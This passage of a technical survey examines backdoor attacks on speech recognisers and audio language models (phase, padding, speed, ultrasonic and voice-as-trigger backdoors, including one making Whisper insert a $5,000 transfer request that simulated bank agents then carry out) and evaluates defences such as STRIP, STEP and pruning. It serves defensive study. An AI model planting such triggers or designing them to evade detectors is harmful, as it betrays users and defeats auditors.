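ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector never receive the phase, so they must detect the trigger in the magnitudes. An all-pass filter preserves the magnitudes of a single Fourier transform over the whole recording, but it changes the frame-by-frame magnitudes that a front end computes.

The GDBack filter delays the energy peak around 4,000 Hz by about one spectrogram column wherever a sound starts or stops suddenly, as in the burst of air in a "t". The middle of a steady vowel shows almost no delay. A person looking at the spectrogram can easily miss a one-column shift in a few bands, but a network can combine these shifts across the whole clip.

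The results of a test on a finished ECAPA-TDNN model fit this explanation. Xiong and colleagues trained the model on their usual trigger, then changed the number of filter copies or the sharpness of the filter and measured how often the backdoor still worked. Converting those settings into the longest delay that each one produces puts both sets of results on one scale:

| Longest delay | Attack success rate |
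|---|---|
| 2.4 ms | 0.60% |
| 4.8 ms | 16.60% |
| 5.7 ms | 39.20% |
| 7.1 ms | 67.90% |
| 7.8 ms | 85.30% |
| 9.5 ms | 94.40% |
| 11.9 ms (as trained) | 98.70% |
| 14.3 ms | 99.80% |
| 61.9 ms | 95.70% |

Success rose steadily with the delay up to 14.3 ms, whichever setting produced the delay, and passed 50% at 6 or 7 ms, a little over half the usual 10 ms step between frames. It was slightly lower at 61.9 ms, perhaps because such a long delay no longer resembles the one in the training clips. The backdoor was also specific to the frequency. Moving the filter's centre from 4,000 to 3,500 Hz cut success to 0.90%, because sound at 4,000 Hz was then delayed by only about 3 ms.

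In another test, the group separated the phase and magnitude of triggered recordings. The model output the target 99.80% of the time with the altered phase alone and 0.30% of the time with the magnitude alone, about the same as for clean recordings. Whether this contradicts the explanation above depends on how they made the split, which they don't specify. If they split the whole recording at once, the magnitude-only version is the clean recording, because an all-pass filter doesn't change that magnitude. If they split it frame by frame, the magnitudes should already have contained the late energy, and the result would be harder to explain.

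PhaseBack probably affects the magnitudes in another way. Overlapping and adding the frames rebuilds the sound. In natural speech, each component's phase advances from one frame to the next by an amount that depends on its frequency. If the attacker sets the phase to the same value in every frame, the rebuilt low frequencies tend to repeat once per frame, or 100 times a second for a 10 ms step. That moves energy towards 100 Hz and away from the pitch of the voice. StealthPhase has a similar side effect, since phase borrowed from another recording doesn't fit the magnitudes it is combined with. Its effect should be weaker, because much of the speech above 3 kHz is hiss whose phase is irregular anyway. That may be why StealthPhase did worse than the others on the spectral networks.

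RawNet3 reads the raw waveform, so it needs no such leak. On LibriSpeech, PhaseBack and GDBack still did worse on RawNet3 than on either spectral network, and PhaseBack did much worse on VoxCeleb1. Direct access to phase seems to give the attacker little advantage, and the changes in short-time magnitudes are enough to plant a backdoor.

### Phase triggers after conversion and playback

Xiong and colleagues played 200 triggered recordings for each network through a smartphone and recorded them with a computer 1 m away, in an ordinary room. The attack success rate was 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN, 99% on x-vector and 78% on RawNet3, down from 96% in the digital test. A delay between frequencies should survive being played over the air fairly well because it doesn't depend on when the recording starts. Shifting the recording by 80 ms made no difference in their digital tests.

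The paper doesn't report how often recordings without the trigger, played the same way, were classified as the target. This matters because rooms make these networks unreliable. With simulated echoes lasting half a second, ECAPA-TDNN's clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 55.3%, while the attack success rate was still 89.6%. The test also covers only replayed recordings, because the attacker has to filter the speech before playing it and a person talking to the device can't delay part of their own voice.

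The same missing comparison affects the results for file conversion. After a low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz, GDBack still appeared to succeed on 96.82% to 98.92% of recordings. A sharp filter would leave only frequencies that the trigger delays by 2 ms or less, and delays that short had almost no effect in the other tests. Either the filter was gradual enough to let part of the 4,000 Hz region through, or the filtered recordings were often identified as the target even without a trigger. ECAPA-TDNN identified only 13.59% of clean recordings correctly after this filter, so many of its errors could have been in favor of the target. Resampling to 8 kHz raises the same doubt, with success between 78.40% and 96.72% but clean accuracy as low as 9.98%. The tests did not include MP3 or AAC.

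Nobody seems to have reported an over-the-air test of PhaseBack. Wang and colleagues note that most work on audio backdoors has been limited to the digital setting, and Xiong's group reports only digital results for StealthPhase.

It is uncertain whether people can hear GDBack, because Xiong's group tested its sound quality with three automatic predictors and no listeners. A long enough delay in one frequency band turns a click into a short chirp. One predictor gave clean speech an average of 4.08 and GDBack 4.03. It gave pitch boosting only 1.29, although Cai and colleagues' listeners had found nearly all pitch-boosted clips natural. Either Xiong's group rebuilt the pitch trigger badly or the predictor is a poor guide to what people notice. Whisper's word error rate rose only from 6.48% to 6.73% with GDBack, which is clearer evidence that the words stay intelligible.

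### Silence at the end of the file

Audio software often pads short recordings to a standard length, usually with silence. PaddingBack, from Ye's group, uses such padding as its trigger. The attacker adds 600 samples (37.5 ms at 16 kHz) to the end of the recording, either zeros or a copy of the recording's beginning (wrap padding).

A network can detect 37.5 ms of zeros because a microphone records noise even in a quiet room, which keeps its samples changing by a few steps. At least one 25 ms frame fits entirely inside the added zeros and contains no energy, so its log energy drops to the lowest value the software allows. Wrap padding contains ordinary sound, so the network must respond to something else, perhaps the sudden jump where the end of the recording meets its beginning.

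In *Evil Operation*, with 10% of the data poisoned, both versions of the attack succeeded on 98.80% to 99.87% of recordings against RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Padding lengths from 400 to 800 samples worked about equally well. Two voice activity detectors did not detect the padding, probably because it is shorter than the pauses they look for.

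Xiong and colleagues could not reproduce these results. With the same amount of padding and 5% poisoning, they got success rates between 25.56% and 82.97%. A likely reason is that they kept each clip at its original length, so the padding could not make the file longer. The lower poisoning rate is unlikely to be the main reason, because Ye's group had tried rates from 2% to 10% and found that success improved little beyond a certain point. Many training programs use a random few seconds of each recording, which usually excludes a trigger at the very end of the file. Others pad short clips with zeros, so clean recordings might activate a backdoor that responds to trailing zeros.

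PaddingBack has not been tested over the air. Ye's group says it would need further training to work that way, and *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (2023), the later version of the paper, still claims success only "over-the-line", meaning in digital form. Further training could not make the version that pads with zeros work over the air, because a loudspeaker playing zeros is silent and the microphone would record room noise instead.

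### Compression and playback speed

Compression can also serve as a trigger. The CBA attack (2025) runs the poisoned clips through an audio compressor. Xiong and colleagues describe the trigger as specific to each sample, because a compressor alters each recording differently. The clips still share a kind of damage, such as the loss of weak components that louder ones mask. If a front end doesn't model masking, these gaps can show up in the features it extracts.

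The attacker has to make this damage distinctive. LibriSpeech comes from audiobook MP3s and VoxCeleb1 from online videos, so every clip in them has already been compressed. A trigger that resembled ordinary compression would activate on ordinary files, and the clean clips would also weaken the link between the damage and the target label. Playing the recording in a room would fill many of the gaps with noise. Xiong's group cites no over-the-air test of CBA.

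Changing the playback speed is a more robust kind of file-handling trigger, though anyone who knows the speaker might hear it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Speed Master* that people speak at different speeds and many platforms let users speed up or slow down recordings, so a listener without the original has no reason to be suspicious. They poisoned only 0.6% of the data, reached an attack success rate above 99% in digital tests, and report that the attack also works in the real world. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the attack with 5% poisoning, its success rates held up better than PaddingBack's, ranging from 92.59% to 99.93% across the same six combinations of speech and network. Changing the speed stretches or shortens every sound, so format conversion or a noisy room does not easily remove the trigger.

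## Finding a hidden trigger in the data, the model or the input, 2018 to 2026

People looking for a backdoor usually know neither the trigger nor the target, and the methods they can use depend on their access. A company that trained its own recogniser can inspect both the training clips and the network. A company that downloaded a finished model can inspect only the network, and a customer of an online service can only send recordings and read the answers.

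Most of the methods come from research on images. Wen and colleagues report that the earlier survey by Yan's group found a lack of effective audio defences and asked whether image methods could be transferred to audio. Kamel and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to March 2026, write that research on audio poisoning still has no standard benchmarks.

### Checking the training clips

If 80 of the roughly 13,640 clips in the ten-word training set of Koffas and colleagues carry the 21 kHz tone, an auditor who plays 500 random clips will come across three of them on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. With 20 poisoned clips, the chance of finding none is nearly half. The auditor can't hear the tone but can hear that a clip labelled "off" contains the word "stop". Volunteers also mislabel clips by accident, so three wrong labels in 500 are weak evidence of a backdoor.

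Listening to a sample of clips from each label works better than sampling the whole dataset, because the attacker gives every mislabelled clip the same label. If the attacker had added 80 mislabelled clips to "off", five or six in a sample of 100 clips with that label would be wrong, while accidental errors would be spread over all ten words. Neither method helps against clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned clips are correctly labelled.

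Counting the clips under each label can also expose an attack when there are many labels. A commonly used part of LibriSpeech has 28,539 recordings of 251 speakers, or about 114 each. Poisoning 5% of the recordings in the ordinary way moves about 1,400 of them to one speaker, who then has 13 times as many as anyone else. Even a rate of 0.6% would more than double that speaker's share. Many of the high success rates in speaker recognition come from poisoning at 5% or more, which a victim who counted the labels would notice.

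A spectrogram can reveal an ultrasonic trigger only if it covers the trigger's frequencies. Many speech tools draw nothing above 8 kHz, so they don't show a 21 kHz tone in a 44.1 kHz file. Files sampled at 16 kHz have already lost any ultrasonic carrier, so dataset maintainers should check the upper band in the original uploads, before conversion. This check misses triggers that imitate demodulated ultrasound, because those clips never contained any ultrasound.

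### Two groups under one label

Other methods examine the trained network's activations, the few hundred numbers it computes for each clip just before its final decision. The network classifies genuine clips of "off" by the word and poisoned clips by the trigger, so the two groups may have different activations even if they sound alike.

Researchers at IBM proposed activation clustering in 2018. For each label, the defender collects the activations, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with the k-means algorithm. A clean label usually splits into two groups of similar size, so a small, distinct group is suspicious. In the same year, Tran, Li and Madry proposed spectral signatures. Their method finds the direction in which the activations under one label vary most, scores each clip by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and removes the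 highest scorers. The developer then retrains the model on the remaining clips.

Neither method depends on whether people can hear the trigger. But a few dozen poisoned clips are a small statistical target, which a simple model makes clear. Let ε be the poisoned share of the clips with one label, d the distance between the average poisoned clip and the average clean one, and σ the standard deviation of the clean clips in the direction where they vary most. Separating the poisoned group accounts for ε(1 − ε)d² of the variance. Splitting the clean clips down the middle accounts for 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ², if they follow a bell curve. K-means looks for the split that accounts for the most variance, so it isolates the poisoned group only if

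ε(1 − ε)d² > 0.64σ²

Spectral signatures need ε(1 − ε)d² to exceed σ², though a smaller value is enough if the clean clips also vary in the direction of the trigger. The table applies both conditions to Koffas and colleagues' ten-word set, assuming 1,364 genuine clips of "off".

| Poisoned clips | Share of clips labelled "off" | Smallest d for clustering | Smallest d for spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
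| 20 | 1.4% | 6.7σ | 8.4σ |
| 80 | 5.5% | 3.5σ | 4.4σ |
| 680 (5% of all data) | 33% | 1.7σ | 2.1σ |

A strong trigger might still move the activations by 7σ, so these methods could catch even a small attack. They are much less likely to catch a trigger that the network has only partly learned, and an attacker who controls the training can push the two groups together on purpose. For such cases, Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 method that follows how each input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer instead of relying on a single layer.

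### Repairing a finished model

A defender who has only the network and some clean speech can try to remove the backdoor without finding the trigger. Pruning assumes that the neurons a backdoor uses are inactive on clean speech. The defender runs clean clips through the network, deletes the least active neurons and stops when accuracy begins to fall. Fine-pruning, from 2018, adds fine-tuning, or further training on clean data.

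However, an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary speech needs instead of idle ones. A voice raised in pitch probably uses such neurons anyway. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier work that pruning left the pitch-boosting attack with a success rate of about 65%. For fine-tuning it gives 65% in one passage and 45% in another, and the backdoor would still work at either rate.

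Fine-tuning on clean clips doesn't train the model to ignore the trigger, so the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes to the network. *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026) shows how much this fading depends on the model and the data. Its backdoors respond to one person's voice and make the model output a fixed phrase. The table gives attack success rates before and after further training on clean speech.

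| Model and target | Before | After parliamentary speeches | After celebrity recordings without the target | After celebrity recordings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

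Whisper lost its backdoor whatever new data was used, but Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio, lost it reliably only when the new data included correctly transcribed speech from the target. A defender who doesn't know the target has no reason to include that speech. For an ultrasonic or phase trigger, the equivalent would be correctly labelled clips that contain the trigger, and anyone who could make those would already have found the trigger. The test covers only two targets. The attacker also fine-tuned the models directly, so a backdoor from poisoned data might fade at a different rate.

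### Overlaying other recordings

Gao and colleagues published STRIP in 2019 to test each input as it arrives. The defender mixes the recording with several clean clips, one at a time, and sends each mixture to the model. A mixture of "stop" and "left" should make a normal recogniser's prediction uncertain. If the recording contains a strong trigger, the model keeps returning the attacker's target label whichever clip is mixed in.

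STRIP measures the confusion by entropy. If the model gives each word a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

With ten words, the entropy H reaches its maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, when each word has a probability of 10%. If a mixture of "stop" and "left" gets 45% for each of those words and the other eight share the remaining 10%, the entropy is 1.67 bits. If a trigger keeps "off" at 99% and the other nine words share 1%, the entropy is 0.11 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the overlays and flags a recording whose average is unusually low compared with clean recordings.

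STRIP should easily catch a 21 kHz tone. Mixing two clips in equal parts cuts the tone's energy to a quarter, but what remains is still a very large change in an almost empty frequency band, and the overlaid speech doesn't reach that high.

STRIP can miss a faint trigger within the speech band. The ripple trigger, by its designers' figures, has 44% of the noise's power. When STRIP mixes the recording with another clip, the trigger keeps a quarter of its power, and each clip contributes a quarter of its own noise. The trigger then has only 22% of the combined noise's power, so a network would need about four times as many spectrogram cells to detect it, and the second voice covers many of those cells. With the trigger masked, the model is as uncertain as it would be with clean speech, and STRIP passes the recording. The attack still works because the model receives the original recording without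 the overlay.

Wang and colleagues' tests fit this reasoning, although they didn't include the ripple trigger. STRIP's AUC was at least 99.97% for tones and everyday sounds but only about 76% for triggers that change the emotion of the voice or the echo of the room. STRIP also needs the model's probabilities, but many commercial services return only the answer.

### Resampling, filtering and compression

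A defender can also process every recording to try to destroy any trigger, instead of trying to detect it. Each kind of processing removes some triggers and leaves others.

| Processing | Can remove or weaken | Leaves mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to 16 kHz | Directly recorded ultrasound, data in the last bits | Sound recovered from ultrasound, masked signals, raised pitch, phase changes below 8 kHz |
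| Low-pass filter at 4 kHz | Short high-pitched signals | Raised pitch, low tones |
| MP3 or AAC compression | Data in the last bits, components that speech masks | Loud tones, raised pitch, changes of speed |
| Voice activity detection | Sounds in the pauses | Sounds during speech, changes to the voice |

Filters stronger than a conversion to 16 kHz are harder to justify because they remove part of the speech. Li, Zeng and colleagues tried a 3 kHz filter against Vrifle, and it had this effect.

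The effect of processing also depends on whether the developer applies it to the training clips, to later recordings or to both. If resampling the training clips removes the trigger, the network never learns it. If the trigger survives, the network learns the processed version, and applying the same processing to later recordings won't stop it. Processing only the later recordings can break the match between the trigger and what the network learned, but an attacker can anticipate this by adding processed copies to the training data. Tuner similarly redesigned its tones for the median filter and recovered most of its success rate.

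### Testing a recording in two opposite ways

STEP (Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tests a recording both by overlaying another voice and by making mild changes, such as adding a little noise. Clean speech usually keeps its label through the mild changes and loses it under the overlay. A triggered recording may instead keep its label under the overlay if the trigger is strong, or revert to the correct label after a mild change if the trigger is fragile.

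For each recording, the detector goes through these steps:

1. It asks the model for its answer to the unaltered recording.
2. It mixes the recording with clean utterances in three proportions, using five random utterances for each, and notes how often the answer changes.
3. It applies 11 mild distortions, including added noise, simulated echo, resampling, low-pass filtering and changes of speed, and notes which of them change the answer.
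4. Two support vector machines, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual the two sets of results are. The detector combines the scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech.

The detector needs only the model's outputs, so a customer of an online service could use it. Checking each recording takes 26 queries in addition to the first.

Wang and colleagues tested STEP on an x-vector network trained to identify the 251 LibriSpeech speakers. They planted seven backdoors, one at a time, and each succeeded on at least 95.8% of triggered recordings.

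| Trigger | STRIP, AUC | STEP, AUC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Tone described as ultrasonic | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Everyday sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Raised pitch with a masked signal | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Audio effects | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Emotional voice conversion | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
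| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

Both halves of the test are necessary. Overlays alone gave an AUC of 99.84% for the sine tone but 58.13%, close to guessing, for the room echo. Mild distortions alone gave 89.52% for the sine tone and 94.04% for the room echo.

Two other methods from image research, SCALE-UP and NEO, did no better than chance. SCALE-UP makes the input louder to see whether the answer stays the same, but many audio models first adjust every recording to a standard loudness, which cancels the change. NEO hides 100 ms of the recording at a time, which does little to a trigger that covers the whole clip. A third method, TeCo, scored as low as 4.77% on one trigger. Reversing its results would have made it accurate on that trigger, but a defender wouldn't know to do so. TeCo scored 85.36% on the "ultrasonic" tone but worse than chance on every other trigger, so that tone behaved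 differently from the ordinary sine tone.

Wang and colleagues describe the tone as inaudible and high-frequency and credit it to Koffas and colleagues, but it is doubtful that it was ultrasonic. Both of their datasets are sampled at 16 kHz, which is too low a rate for ultrasound. The backdoor succeeded on every triggered recording, so the network must have received some signal. Either the group raised the sampling rate, as Koffas and colleagues did, or the tone was at a lower frequency than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues didn't include the tone in their over-the-air tests. STEP would probably catch a real 21 kHz tone, because the tone should dominate an overlay and vanish when STEP resamples the recording to 16 kHz.

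None of the seven triggers used phase, so STEP's performance on GDBack or PhaseBack is unknown. Changing a recording's speed might expose GDBack. Slowing a recording by 10% moves the delayed region from 4,000 to 3,600 Hz, and Xiong and colleagues found that their backdoor almost stopped working when they moved the region to 3,500 Hz. But the slowed recording would also have to be clear enough for the model to identify the real speaker.

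Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, which makes the results harder to apply to a careful attacker. If that means 20% of all the LibriSpeech clips, the target had about 5,700 poisoned recordings and 114 genuine ones. A network trained on that many poisoned clips probably responds to a trigger much more strongly than one trained on a few dozen, and the overlay test detects strong responses.

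The method worked nearly as well after one change to the set-up, such as using a different network for the same task or the same type of network for single-word recognition. Changing both the network and the task lowered the AUC to 92.6% with a convolutional network and 91.5% with a recurrent one, and raised the equal error rate to between 10% and 12%. The AUC was 99.8% in speaker verification with a tone as the trigger.

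The group also played three of the triggers (the sine tone, the everyday sound and the room echo) through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. About 175 of the 180 recordings activated the backdoor, and STEP flagged all of those. This result covers only triggered recordings, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in a room. Clean speech played through the same loudspeaker might also look unusual to a detector that learned from clean files.

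At an error rate of 4.54%, someone who gives an assistant 20 commands a day would have nearly one a day refused. The equal error rate also assumes that the defender picks the best threshold for each attack, which isn't possible without knowing the attack. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger is unlikely to evade both halves of the test, since one that survives distortion must be present throughout the signal and would therefore dominate an overlay. They didn't test an attack designed to evade both. The ripple trigger is a possible counterexample, because it occupies the whole clip and kept working after coarse rounding and median filtering, but seems to disappear under an overlay.

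### A detector built for raised pitch

In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues built a detector for one known trigger, the raised pitch with a short masked signal that Cai and colleagues introduced. The detector measures the energy near the short signal's expected frequency in each frame and marks frames where that energy is far above average. It also measures the speaker's average pitch, the energy above 4 kHz and the variation in both. It combines these into a score and flags clips whose score exceeds a threshold.

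A convolutional network classifies each user account from ten three-second clips. It separates legitimate accounts from those with triggers and those where an attacker has replaced half the clips with someone else's voice. Each kind of attacked account made up 5% of the data.

The first stage flagged every account that contained the trigger. It also flagged 28 of about 940 legitimate VoxCeleb accounts and 30 of about 2,100 from LibriSpeech, and set aside another 59 and 112 accounts, respectively, for a person to check. Processing took four to six seconds per account, which is acceptable at enrolment.

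After both stages, Mohammadi and colleagues report attack success rates of 4.17% on LibriSpeech, 11.11% on VoxCeleb and 15.22% on the two combined. They compare these with 95–100% without a defence, a figure taken from Cai and colleagues' tests on single spoken words rather than measured on their own system. The samples were also small, so one more missed account would have changed the LibriSpeech or VoxCeleb rate considerably. The LibriSpeech test set had 534 accounts, of which about 27 should have contained triggers, and 4.17% is one in 24. The VoxCeleb rate is one in nine.

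The published formulas contain mistakes that make the work harder to repeat. The formula for raising the pitch multiplies the whole spectrum by a single number, which makes a clip louder without changing its pitch. The rule for classifying accounts labels an account legitimate when most of its clips look triggered. These are probably misprints, since the plots show that the triggered accounts did have higher pitch.

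The detector wasn't tested on ultrasonic or phase triggers and probably wouldn't find them. GDBack leaves the strength of every frequency almost unchanged, so an energy measure has almost nothing to detect. A 1 kHz tone recovered from ultrasound is below the 4 kHz boundary and probably far from the frequency of the expected signal. The threshold comes from a search over accounts whose status was already known, so the defender needs examples of the attack. A high average pitch raises the score, so people with naturally high voices may be flagged more often. Mohammadi and colleagues don't report separate results for women or children.

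### Whisper and audio language models

Most of these methods assume that the model picks from a fixed list of words or people. Newer recognisers transcribe whole sentences, and audio language models can also answer questions or act on requests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that STEP would need a different measure for transcripts, such as the share of characters that change, because one wrong word doesn't mean a backdoor has stopped working.

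*Hidden in Plain Sound*, by Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, shows that poisoning also works on Whisper. In its scenario, the victim downloads a set of spoken instructions to adapt Whisper for a laboratory robot. Seven people recorded 100 instructions each, such as an order to bring a ball to a particular robot arm. The attacker adds copies with factory noise to make the dataset more attractive, and poisons some recordings by adding an everyday sound to the audio and a chosen phrase to the transcript. Whisper Tiny, the smallest version, with 39 million parameters, learned to write whole phrases in response to the sounds.

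They then put a voice activity detector, Silero, in front of Whisper to remove the sounds. How well this worked varied with the sound and the test conditions, and depended heavily on the detector's settings. They therefore question the earlier finding that such a detector can't stop PaddingBack, since that test didn't report its settings. Their own trigger is a favourable case for the detector, because it sits next to the instruction and can be cut out without losing any words.

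Audio language models are also vulnerable. In *Hidden in the Noise* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues planted triggers such as added noise and a changed speaking rate, aiming for a model that gives harmful responses when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally. The noise triggers had an average attack success rate of 88.7%. A safety test without the trigger would miss the problem.

A speech language model combines an encoder that turns sound into numbers, a layer that adapts these numbers, and a language model that writes the answer. Developers often reuse an encoder that someone else trained, so one encoder can end up in many products. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), by Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, studies how a backdoor spreads through these parts. This matters for repair because replacing the language model would not remove a backdoor in the encoder.

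As of October 2026, nobody seems to have clearly demonstrated an ultrasonic backdoor in a large speech model, although such work could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest candidate is *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), which concerns triggers that an attacker can deliver in the physical world and cites Zheng and colleagues' attack with demodulated ultrasound. Whisper's conversion to 16 kHz removes a plain 21 kHz tone but not a sound demodulated from ultrasound, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a large model can learn a noise as a trigger. This combination still has to be tested with a real microphone, and there is no obvious reason why it should fail.

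### When the voice is the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger*, the attacker fine-tunes a speech model so that it behaves differently when one particular person speaks. This takes more access than adding a few poisoned clips to a dataset, but afterwards the attacker doesn't have to play any added sound or be near the device.

The attacker first trains the model to recognise speakers as well as transcribe them, which makes the speaker's identity more prominent inside the network. The attacker then trains it on recordings of the target labelled with the attacker's text and recordings of other people labelled with correct transcripts. Two minutes of real speech from the target and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program were enough. The recordings were of public figures, with the actor Judi Dench as the main target.

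Whisper-medium produced the attacker's phrase on 90.2% of new recordings of one actor, and Parakeet, another recogniser, on 97.0%. For four other actors, the attack's average success rate with Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%. In another test, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of the first actor's transcripts. When four language-model agents in a simulated bank received the altered Whisper transcripts, they made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases.

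An input filter can't remove this trigger without removing the voice. Moderate noise and echo lowered the attack's success rate only from 90.2% to between 81% and 84%. Limiting the sound to the telephone band, 300 to 3,400 Hz, lowered it to 53.2% on average, but the result varied so much between the three training runs that the band limit probably disabled the backdoor in some and barely affected it in others. STEP would probably do badly here too, because a voice usually stays recognizable under mild distortion but not when another voice covers it, and STEP learns that pattern as normal.

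Another possible defence is to change the speaker's voice. Software that anonymises a speaker by altering the resonances of the voice reduced the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium to 7.3% for Dev Patel and 3.4% for Naomi Watts. Software that rebuilt the speech in a different voice reduced it to zero for Patel. When the attacker included anonymised recordings in the fine-tuning, the rates rose again to between 52.6% and 99.1%. To interpret this recovery, other people's speech should be tested after the same processing. If the software gives everybody a similar voice, the model may have learned to respond to that voice, and the backdoor would then activate for many users and be easier to notice.

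These backdoors leave other traces. Anyone comparing the backdoored Whisper-medium with the original would see that its word error rate on FLEURS, a collection of read sentences, rose from 6.69% to 13.24%. The smaller Qwen model produced the attacker's phrase on 26% of FLEURS recordings by people other than the target. The added bank request also appears in the transcript, so a person or program can find it by comparing the transcript with the audio, but can't tell from the text why it is there.

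Someone with access to the network might detect the change more directly. After the first stage of training, the difference between the target and other speakers became one of the strongest patterns in the last layers of Whisper's encoder, whereas a backdoor planted without that stage barely showed up there. Spectral signatures are a method for finding this kind of pattern, but a defender would probably need recordings of the target among the test clips to see it. The group leaves this sort of audit to future work.
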